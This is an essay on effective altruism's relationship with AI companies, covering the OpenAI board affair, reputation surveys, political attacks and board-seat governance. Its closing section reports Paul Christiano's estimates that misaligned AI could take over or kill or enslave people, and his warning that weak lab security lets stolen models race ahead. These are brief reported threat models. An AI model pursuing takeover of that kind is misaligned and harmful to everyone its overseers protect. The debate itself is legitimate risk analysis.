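In May 2026, EA Forum users again discussed whether safety advocates had made their own enemies. In *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, the charity founder Abraham Rowe (2026) had called the "immense, undemocratic political spending" around AI safety unsettling, while noting that its enemies were spending more too. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that those enemies probably existed because the movement had sought power so intensely. Even opponents acting in bad faith have to choose a target, and Shah asked why they had chosen effective altruists over people who work on AI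 ethics. He also asked why SB 1047, California's failed AI safety bill of 2024, had caused such a fight when much more burdensome AI bills went almost unnoticed.

Mike Levine thought Shah was giving the opponents too much credit. He argued that they would say anything that helped them win, and that they had used money from Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, to accuse the New York politician Alex Bores of being too close to Palantir. He said commercial interests and dislike of regulation long predated the power-seeking, which had "merely activated and organized opposition that was always latently there". He also thought blaming safety advocates for the conflict treated an unregulated industry as the natural order of things. Another user, Tobias Häberli, suggested that opponents would attack anyone whose ideas appealed to policymakers, including people who had gained their influence openly.

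Shah insisted that there had been no conflict to begin with, and that his critics were assuming what he was trying to explain. He also withdrew the word "undemocratic", which he had borrowed from Rowe. He said he had nothing against gaining influence, and did it himself, but thought the movement went about it naively.

Levine better explains why AI companies and their investors would resist regulation, and Shah better explains why they talk so much about effective altruism while doing it. The difference matters for board seats because Häberli defends SB 1047 on the grounds that it went through an open democratic process, and board seats can't be defended that way. Nobody outside OpenAI and Open Philanthropy had any say in whether a private funder should get a seat on OpenAI's board.

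### Reputation after FTX and OpenAI

The OpenAI affair was more awkward for effective altruists because they were already associated with a fraud. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* mentioned Toner's and McCauley's work in the movement and said in the next sentence that the movement's reputation had "cratered". Semafor gave weight to Tallinn's doubts because he was both an AI investor and one of the movement's best-known backers.

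There is limited survey evidence on how this affected the movement's standing. Rethink Priorities, a research group, surveyed effective altruists between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024, starting about three weeks after Altman's return. They rated their satisfaction with the community at 6.77 out of 10, compared with 6.99 at the end of 2022, shortly after FTX collapsed, according to David Moss, Jamie Elsey and Willem Sleegers (2024) in *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*. The difference may not be due to events at OpenAI. The three researchers thought satisfaction may have reached its lowest point some time after December 2022 and then recovered, in which case much of the fall came before the board acted.

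Few people outside the movement had an opinion of it to change. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* reports a survey of university students, most of whom had never come across effective altruism. Of the 233 who had, only 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked about it. Among American adults, *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* found no dramatic rise in awareness between May 2022 and October 2023. After the board affair, Rethink Priorities surveyed 4,890 American adults between July and September 2024. It used a loose and a strict test of whether people knew what effective altruism meant, and found that about 2% had really heard of it by the loose test and fewer than 1% by the strict one. Of those who passed the loose test, 70% felt positive about effective altruism and 22% negative, compared with 51% and 38% of those who passed the strict test, according to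 *Pulse 2024*.

A second round, with about 5,600 adults between February and April 2025, found that 65–70% viewed the movement positively and 20–28% negatively, depending on the test. Jamie Elsey and David Moss (2025), in *Wave 2 of Pulse*, saw no reliable change from the year before, which is unsurprising when so few respondents knew what the movement was. Among those who passed the strict test, people who had heard of FTX rated the movement 4.4 on average, against 5.6 for those who hadn't. Elsey cautioned that news of FTX wouldn't necessarily turn the movement's admirers against it, since some of the critics may have heard of effective altruism only because of FTX.

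None of these surveys isolates the effect of the board affair. By 2025, 62% of Americans had heard of OpenAI, but presumably most knew it for ChatGPT rather than its directors. The surveys also polled the general public, but if the worry is that people won't trust an EA-linked director in a crisis, the people who matter are employees, investors and officials. There are no comparable figures for them.

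hbesceli (2026), a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, thinks the movement has worried too much about its image. *My disagreements with CEA’s approach to stewarding EA* argues that FTX damaged trust in the movement as well as its brand. The movement's leaders had supported and celebrated Bankman-Fried, so people who trusted them less afterwards were at least partly right. Better communication can repair a brand, but restoring trust requires better governance, more openness and some accountability.

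On this view, outsiders need some way to check what the directors have done. Giving up board seats to look less ambitious would not provide one, and neither would keeping the seats and explaining them better. The movement did badly at making such checks possible with its first seat at OpenAI, where the best-informed public account of Karnofsky's work is still a forum comment.

### Anthropic, Washington and the charge of capture

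Rowe's post was mainly about Anthropic. About six months before FTX collapsed, he had drafted but never published a warning about Carrick Flynn's campaign for Congress, which Bankman-Fried's money supported. He had the same feeling about Anthropic, though he said it was a legitimate company and did not suspect a major fraud. He was troubled that the supposedly most useful thing to do had also become the best paid and most prestigious. People told him that moving to San Francisco could increase his influence over the future 10 to 1,000 times. He was instead leaving his job to start a small charity, and felt that many in the community thought this was a mistake. He wrote that many people he knew were spending more time trying to influence Anthropic's staff than working out how to do good.

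This is the same reasoning that led Open Philanthropy to OpenAI's board, applied to whole careers. Joe Carlsmith, who had led a research team at Open Philanthropy, moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude, as he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). Karnofsky also works there. One commenter on Rowe's post said that Karnofsky, whose wife is Anthropic's president, had been less convincing than usual when he defended the company's decision to loosen its safety policy.

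Ben West, another forum user, doubted that power had corrupted many people. The examples he had heard were mostly of people who had wanted profit, or held unusual views, from the start. A commenter, calebp, replied that intelligent people who had been corrupted would have thoughtful reasons for what they did, so West's test might never detect them. West then said that the people he knew who regretted building more powerful AI usually said they had known that they disagreed with their leaders but had thought leaving would be worse. A director could easily reason the same way, and might go along with one decision after another to keep her vote while still holding all her original beliefs.

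The Trump administration has the opposite complaint, that effective altruists have too much influence over the industry. In February 2026 it declared Anthropic a supply-chain threat and banned it from government contracts because the company would not allow its models to be used for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. By September officials were attacking the movement by name. Nolan and Forlini reported that the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, called the ideology "dangerous". They describe the attacks as partly an attempt to discredit worry about AI before it leads to legislation. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that a White House memo accused the movement of preferring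 "shrimp over families" and that Trump's adviser David Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

The Palantir executive Shyam Sankar (2026), in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, called effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and compared its followers to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims a special right to direct everyone else. This is almost exactly the reaction Ngo had predicted. But the administration's quarrel with Anthropic was over weapons and surveillance, and its quarrel with the wider movement is over regulation. Both could have arisen without an effective altruist on any company's board, which helps Levine's side of the argument.

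Other critics think the companies have captured the movement. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Connor Williams, 2026) argues that the movement is too close to the industry and too willing to let AI systems inherit the future, and that humanists should lead instead. The safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, thinks utilitarians inside the companies might risk human extinction to create a universe full of blissful AIs. Émile Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and says its stock market listing will bring the movement billions of dollars.

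Sankar and Williams could both be partly right. People with EA ideas helped to shape Anthropic, and the movement may come to depend on donors whose wealth is in Anthropic shares. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, told eNCA that it would be false to equate the movement with AI safety, and that global health has received much more of its money for years. But he is poorly placed to settle the matter because he was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

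Board seats are now a small part of what these critics object to. Most of the movement's ties to the industry are through employees, donors and friendships, and would remain if Christiano left OpenAI's board and Shah left Anthropic's Trust. Refusing a seat in 2017 might have kept the movement at some distance from the industry, but it would be much harder to restore that distance by resigning one now.

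## The view that the directors' conduct was the problem

Some critics do not object to effective altruists holding board seats. They think the four directors who fired Altman may have had good reasons and a real chance of succeeding, but wasted both by handling the firing badly.

### Politics or principle

In December 2023, Wei Dai asked in John Salter's *Sam Altman / Open AI Discussion Thread* (2023) on the EA Forum what effective altruists should learn from the affair. He thought they had tried to "play politics" with Altman by giving him money and credibility in exchange for a board seat without good grounds for trusting him, mostly refraining from criticising him, and then firing him without warning. Dai wasn't sure whether they should play politics better, play it less and act more on principle, or stick to principle but get better at politics for the times when they had no choice. He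 also thought they might have been in a weak position and handled it reasonably, which is close to Gwern's view.

Politics and principle favour different choices in two of the directors' decisions in 2023. One concerned Toner's paper, for which Dai wrote that Toner had apologised to Altman and OpenAI, though its criticism was mild. Someone playing politics might apologise to keep her seat. On principle, a director whose criticism is accurate has nothing to apologise for, and an apology suggests that directors shouldn't criticise the company in public. Toner may only have been sorry for surprising her colleagues, but whatever she said did not protect her. The Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey found that Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, which McCauley had never said. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, thinks this lie alone was enough to require Altman's dismissal.

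The other decision was whether to warn Altman. It would have been fairer to tell him what he was accused of and hear his answer, and WilmerHale noted that the board did not do so. Toner said in May 2024 that the board kept its plans from him because he would have done everything in his power to undermine it as soon as he had any inkling of them. Her explanation has some support, since the directors had no votes to spare and Sutskever changed sides within days, even though Altman had had no time to prepare.

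The directors might have avoided the choice by acting earlier. Zilis, who is close to Musk and so was not a neutral witness at his trial, testified in 2026 that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about OpenAI launching ChatGPT without telling it, as Robertson, Lopatto and Field reported from the courtroom. The board still had nine members at the launch, and could have openly demanded better information from Altman when nobody's job was at stake. A forum user named Linch guessed in 2023 that at least one of the three directors who left that year would have opposed removing Toner, and that the more politically skilled of them might have found a compromise short of firing Altman.

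The directors did worst on the remaining decisions, which were whether to publish their reasons at once and whether to prepare staff and investors. They should have done both, on principle and for political reasons, because they owed an honest explanation to the people whose work they had just disrupted and also needed those people.

In March 2024, EA Forum users argued about the directors' conduct under *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors*. One doubted that anything had gone wrong and thought people had managed a difficult situation as well as they could. Another replied that the directors' silence was clearly a mistake. The employees' letter had complained about it, and after talking to a couple of employees, the commenter was fairly convinced that they really were uninformed and frustrated. The commenter argued that companies often say little when a chief executive leaves,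 but usually because both sides have agreed to save face. A secret about safety would not have excused the silence either, since the directors could have said that there was a secret without revealing it. The commenter's best guess was that the directors were out of their depth, and perhaps following lawyers' advice to keep quiet. A third user called the directors' conduct "staggering incompetency".

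An explanation from the directors might not have been enough. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury in 2026 that she signed the letter because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. More examples of Altman's dishonesty would not have removed that fear, because she needed reason to believe OpenAI would survive without him. The directors could have given her that only by winning the support of senior staff and Microsoft beforehand, or at least by finding a chief executive who wanted the job.

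The directors expected Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence, to calm the staff while they looked for a permanent replacement for Altman. But according to Mowshowitz, who was summarising Hagey, they did not tell her why they had fired him when they asked her to take over. They did so within a couple of days. Hayden Field reported in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that she texted Altman on the Sunday night or early on the Monday to say the directors had "walked me through all the reasons". Even so, she was the first to sign the employees' letter.

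Toner testified that Murati wanted the board to make the decision look legitimate and was waiting to see how the wind would blow, but "didn't realize that she was the wind", meaning that Murati herself could have made it look legitimate. Murati testified that the board had not followed a trustworthy process or been open about the firing. Each has an interest in blaming the other. Still, the plan depended on Murati, and the directors went ahead without making sure she would support it. Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, and he and the others had been discussing them for weeks. Asking Murati whether she would defend the decision in public would have risked a leak, but the directors were already trusting her with far more by planning to make her chief executive.

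### Why the directors said so little

The directors had reasons for their silence. They were protecting Murati and felt they could not reveal how much of the evidence came from her. Toner also said that people who had had terrible experiences with Altman found it very hard to say so that week, because he could make their lives miserable if he stayed in power, according to FOX Business' *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November*. She told the Wall Street Journal that the company had used an "intimidation tactic" to pressure her into bringing Altman back, Fortune reported.

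Helen Toner also faces legal limits on what she can say. In a 2025 interview with Cognitive Revolution, she explained that former directors, unlike former employees, have continuing duties of confidentiality. Because of the lawsuits, lawyers could also compare her statements and make trouble over small discrepancies. She said she did not want to betray people who had confided in her or drag others into the story. She added that she was not withholding any bigger secret, and that most of what she had left out was almost boring.

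One of her examples suggests how much harm this silence did. In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had warned the board in a letter about a breakthrough called Q*, and many people assumed that this was the real reason for the firing. Toner said in 2025 that the story was "totally false", and that the board had known about the research but had received no such letter. She had not said so earlier because the work was confidential until OpenAI released the models that came out of it. So the public was left for more than a year with a false story that the directors had panicked over a dangerous machine, which fitted the popular idea of an effective altruist.

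These reasons explain the directors' silence in the years after the firing better than their silence that week. A former director can't decide alone to publish a company's secrets, but in November 2023 the four were the board, and a board normally has a large say in what its company discloses. Some of the charges also didn't depend on Murati. Hagey reported that Altman had claimed OpenAI's joint safety board approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and that Toner checked and found it had approved only one. The directors could have cited this, or the fact that Altman had not told them who owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. Publishing either would have carried legal risk, and Altman might have had an answer. But employees would have had something specific to weigh against his account, and the directors wouldn't have had to name a frightened witness.

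Mowshowitz agrees that the board botched the firing, but thinks people enjoy this part of the story too much. He argues that the directors who made those mistakes have left, while Altman, whose behaviour earned the dismissal, is still in charge. That is a fair complaint about how people remember the affair, but it is less useful to future directors of such boards, and Mowshowitz himself says that the next board should explain what it is doing. He also rejects the idea that the board was in a weak position. In his view, Altman blundered seriously by letting three allies leave the board without replacing them, and won because the directors handled the conflict badly.

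### Trusting individuals less

A different criticism concerns the years before 2023, when the movement supported OpenAI and trusted Altman. In a 2024 EA Forum thread about Altman's priorities, one commenter, with FTX also in mind, argued that a plan is risky if it depends on one person or a small, close-knit group resisting money, power and fame. The commenter thought effective altruists were too ready to assume that other effective altruists could resist these temptations.

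The commenter also thought that you can learn little from a short record about how someone will handle temptation. People outside the movement, in the commenter's view, would think it crazy to give someone of about 30 a role that could have a major effect on humanity's future. The commenter argued that we know much more about a 50-year-old who has held positions of growing power for decades, and that we should allow for the difference, but not that nobody under 30 deserves trust. Anyone planning to support someone with a short record, the commenter thought, should first work out what would happen if that person, or the group around them, went rogue.

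The same reasoning counts against the directors. Fortune described Toner in December 2023 as a 31-year-old academic and one of the board's lesser-known members. OpenAI's employees had worked under Altman for years and had far less basis for judging her. When she and her fellow directors asked to be trusted without giving reasons, they asked for the kind of faith that the commenter warns against.

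One person replied that none of this was new and that people would have agreed with it in 2015. An early post about OpenAI had already expressed distrust of Altman. People who went to work there seemed to know that its priorities differed from theirs but thought it was worth doing anyway. The person replying was not sure that they had changed their minds. The original commenter accepted that most effective altruists would have agreed then, but wondered how much weight they had given these worries against everything else. As late as 2021, the EA careers organisation 80,000 Hours was advertising jobs at OpenAI that had nothing to do with safety.

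The commenter also conceded that, because most of OpenAI's money came from elsewhere, it is unclear what effective altruists could have done differently, other than be more careful about encouraging people to work there. If they had trusted Altman less, they might have avoided lending OpenAI their people and reputation, but the company might have grown in much the same way without them.

### Opposite lessons from FTX and OpenAI

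The blogger Scott Alexander, who counts himself an effective altruist, distrusts the lessons people draw from such scandals. After FTX, he wrote, people told the movement to call out a deceptive chief executive quickly, even without conclusive proof. They also said that companies need strong boards, that anyone caught in a scandal should keep quiet until a good lawyer advises otherwise, and that doing the right thing is better than attempting clever calculations. After OpenAI, people said that nobody should accuse a chief executive without conclusive proof, that strong boards are dangerous, that anyone caught in a scandal must tell their side of the story immediately, and that directors who ignore corporate politics will lose at once.

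Alexander admits that the movement "screwed up both times". He argues that if it learns as much as it can from each disaster, it will swing back and forth between opposite mistakes. He compares this to the United States, which failed to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001 and then invaded Iraq, believing that Saddam Hussein was plotting terrorism. He thinks good judgement about when to accuse somebody comes from seeing many cases, and that no single event, however dramatic, should change anyone's mind very much. One forum user found his list of lessons an annoying caricature of what the movement's critics had said.

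Within days of Altman's return, Lovely found it ironic that the movement was being blamed for almost the opposite of what had happened with Bankman-Fried. It had ignored warnings about Bankman-Fried, whereas OpenAI's directors had acted on theirs about Altman. He did not conclude that boards are useless. He thinks effective altruists admire heroic individuals too much, such as Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disregarded a false alarm of a nuclear attack, and would rather they built institutions that can survive being wrong about a few people. He admits that this isn't easy, since OpenAI had such an institution on paper and it did not withstand a charismatic founder backed by a company worth nearly $3 trillion.

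Alexander's objection is strongest on how much proof an accuser needs. The FTX case suggests acting on less proof and the OpenAI case suggests waiting for more, so the two cases can't settle how much is enough. His objection is weaker on whether to keep quiet. Bankman-Fried was a suspect talking to journalists before his trial, whereas OpenAI's directors were announcing their own decision on a day they chose. They could have taken legal advice and written their explanation before they voted, and the FTX case gives no reason against doing so.

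The advice not to depend on one person's virtue also holds up, because both affairs support it. If people already believed it in 2015, it also isn't based only on them. By this standard, Anthropic's plan to give its seven co-founders a majority of the votes on general matters looks risky, however good their intentions. At both Alameda and OpenAI, the people who knew most about the man in charge told only a few others, and the many more who depended on him had little reason to turn against him.

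### Christiano speaks in public

Paul Christiano has spoken much more openly than the directors of 2023 did. In a public lecture in Toronto on 10 November 2026, about two months after joining OpenAI's nonprofit board, he told the audience that for most of them "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident", according to Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about even if companies built AI as fast and easily as they could. He also saw perhaps a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI would kill or enslave people, or disrupt their lives through collateral damage.

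Six days later he told Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of a takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". This is lower than his lecture's figure partly because it covers only a takeover, not the collateral damage. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if the industry did not slow down.

He also asked AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms because he thinks their security is too weak. "I think they should stop that right now," he said of work on algorithms that others could quickly steal, as Constantin reported. He thinks that if a company wanted to slow down because its models were getting out of control, somebody might already have stolen the models or the methods and could race ahead, so slowing down would no longer make anyone safe. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had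 recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that better security would take months, possibly a year.

Toner nearly lost her seat over an academic paper, and Christiano has said much more alarming things to a much larger audience. But he said he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board, and OpenAI knew his opinions when it appointed him. His subject is also easier to discuss in public, because he was warning about a whole industry without accusing a colleague of lying or exposing frightened witnesses. The cases would be more comparable if Christiano criticised a particular OpenAI decision while still on its board.

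Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, thinks Christiano's seat on OpenAI's board undermines his warnings, and asks why people who believe such things don't spend every waking hour "ripping the wires out of the walls". Christiano had already said in September that he joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk. That is a coherent reason to take the seat, but then it is fair to ask what he has managed to change.

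It is impossible to tell that from his interviews. A director who speaks freely may have persuaded his colleagues, or he may be speaking in public because he hasn't. His committee can demand safeguards and stop a release, so it could perhaps insist on better security, but the research he wants to halt happens long before there is a model to release, so he has to rely on persuasion to stop it. He admitted that few people share his view. He thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to it, but he did not say what any of them thought of the idea.
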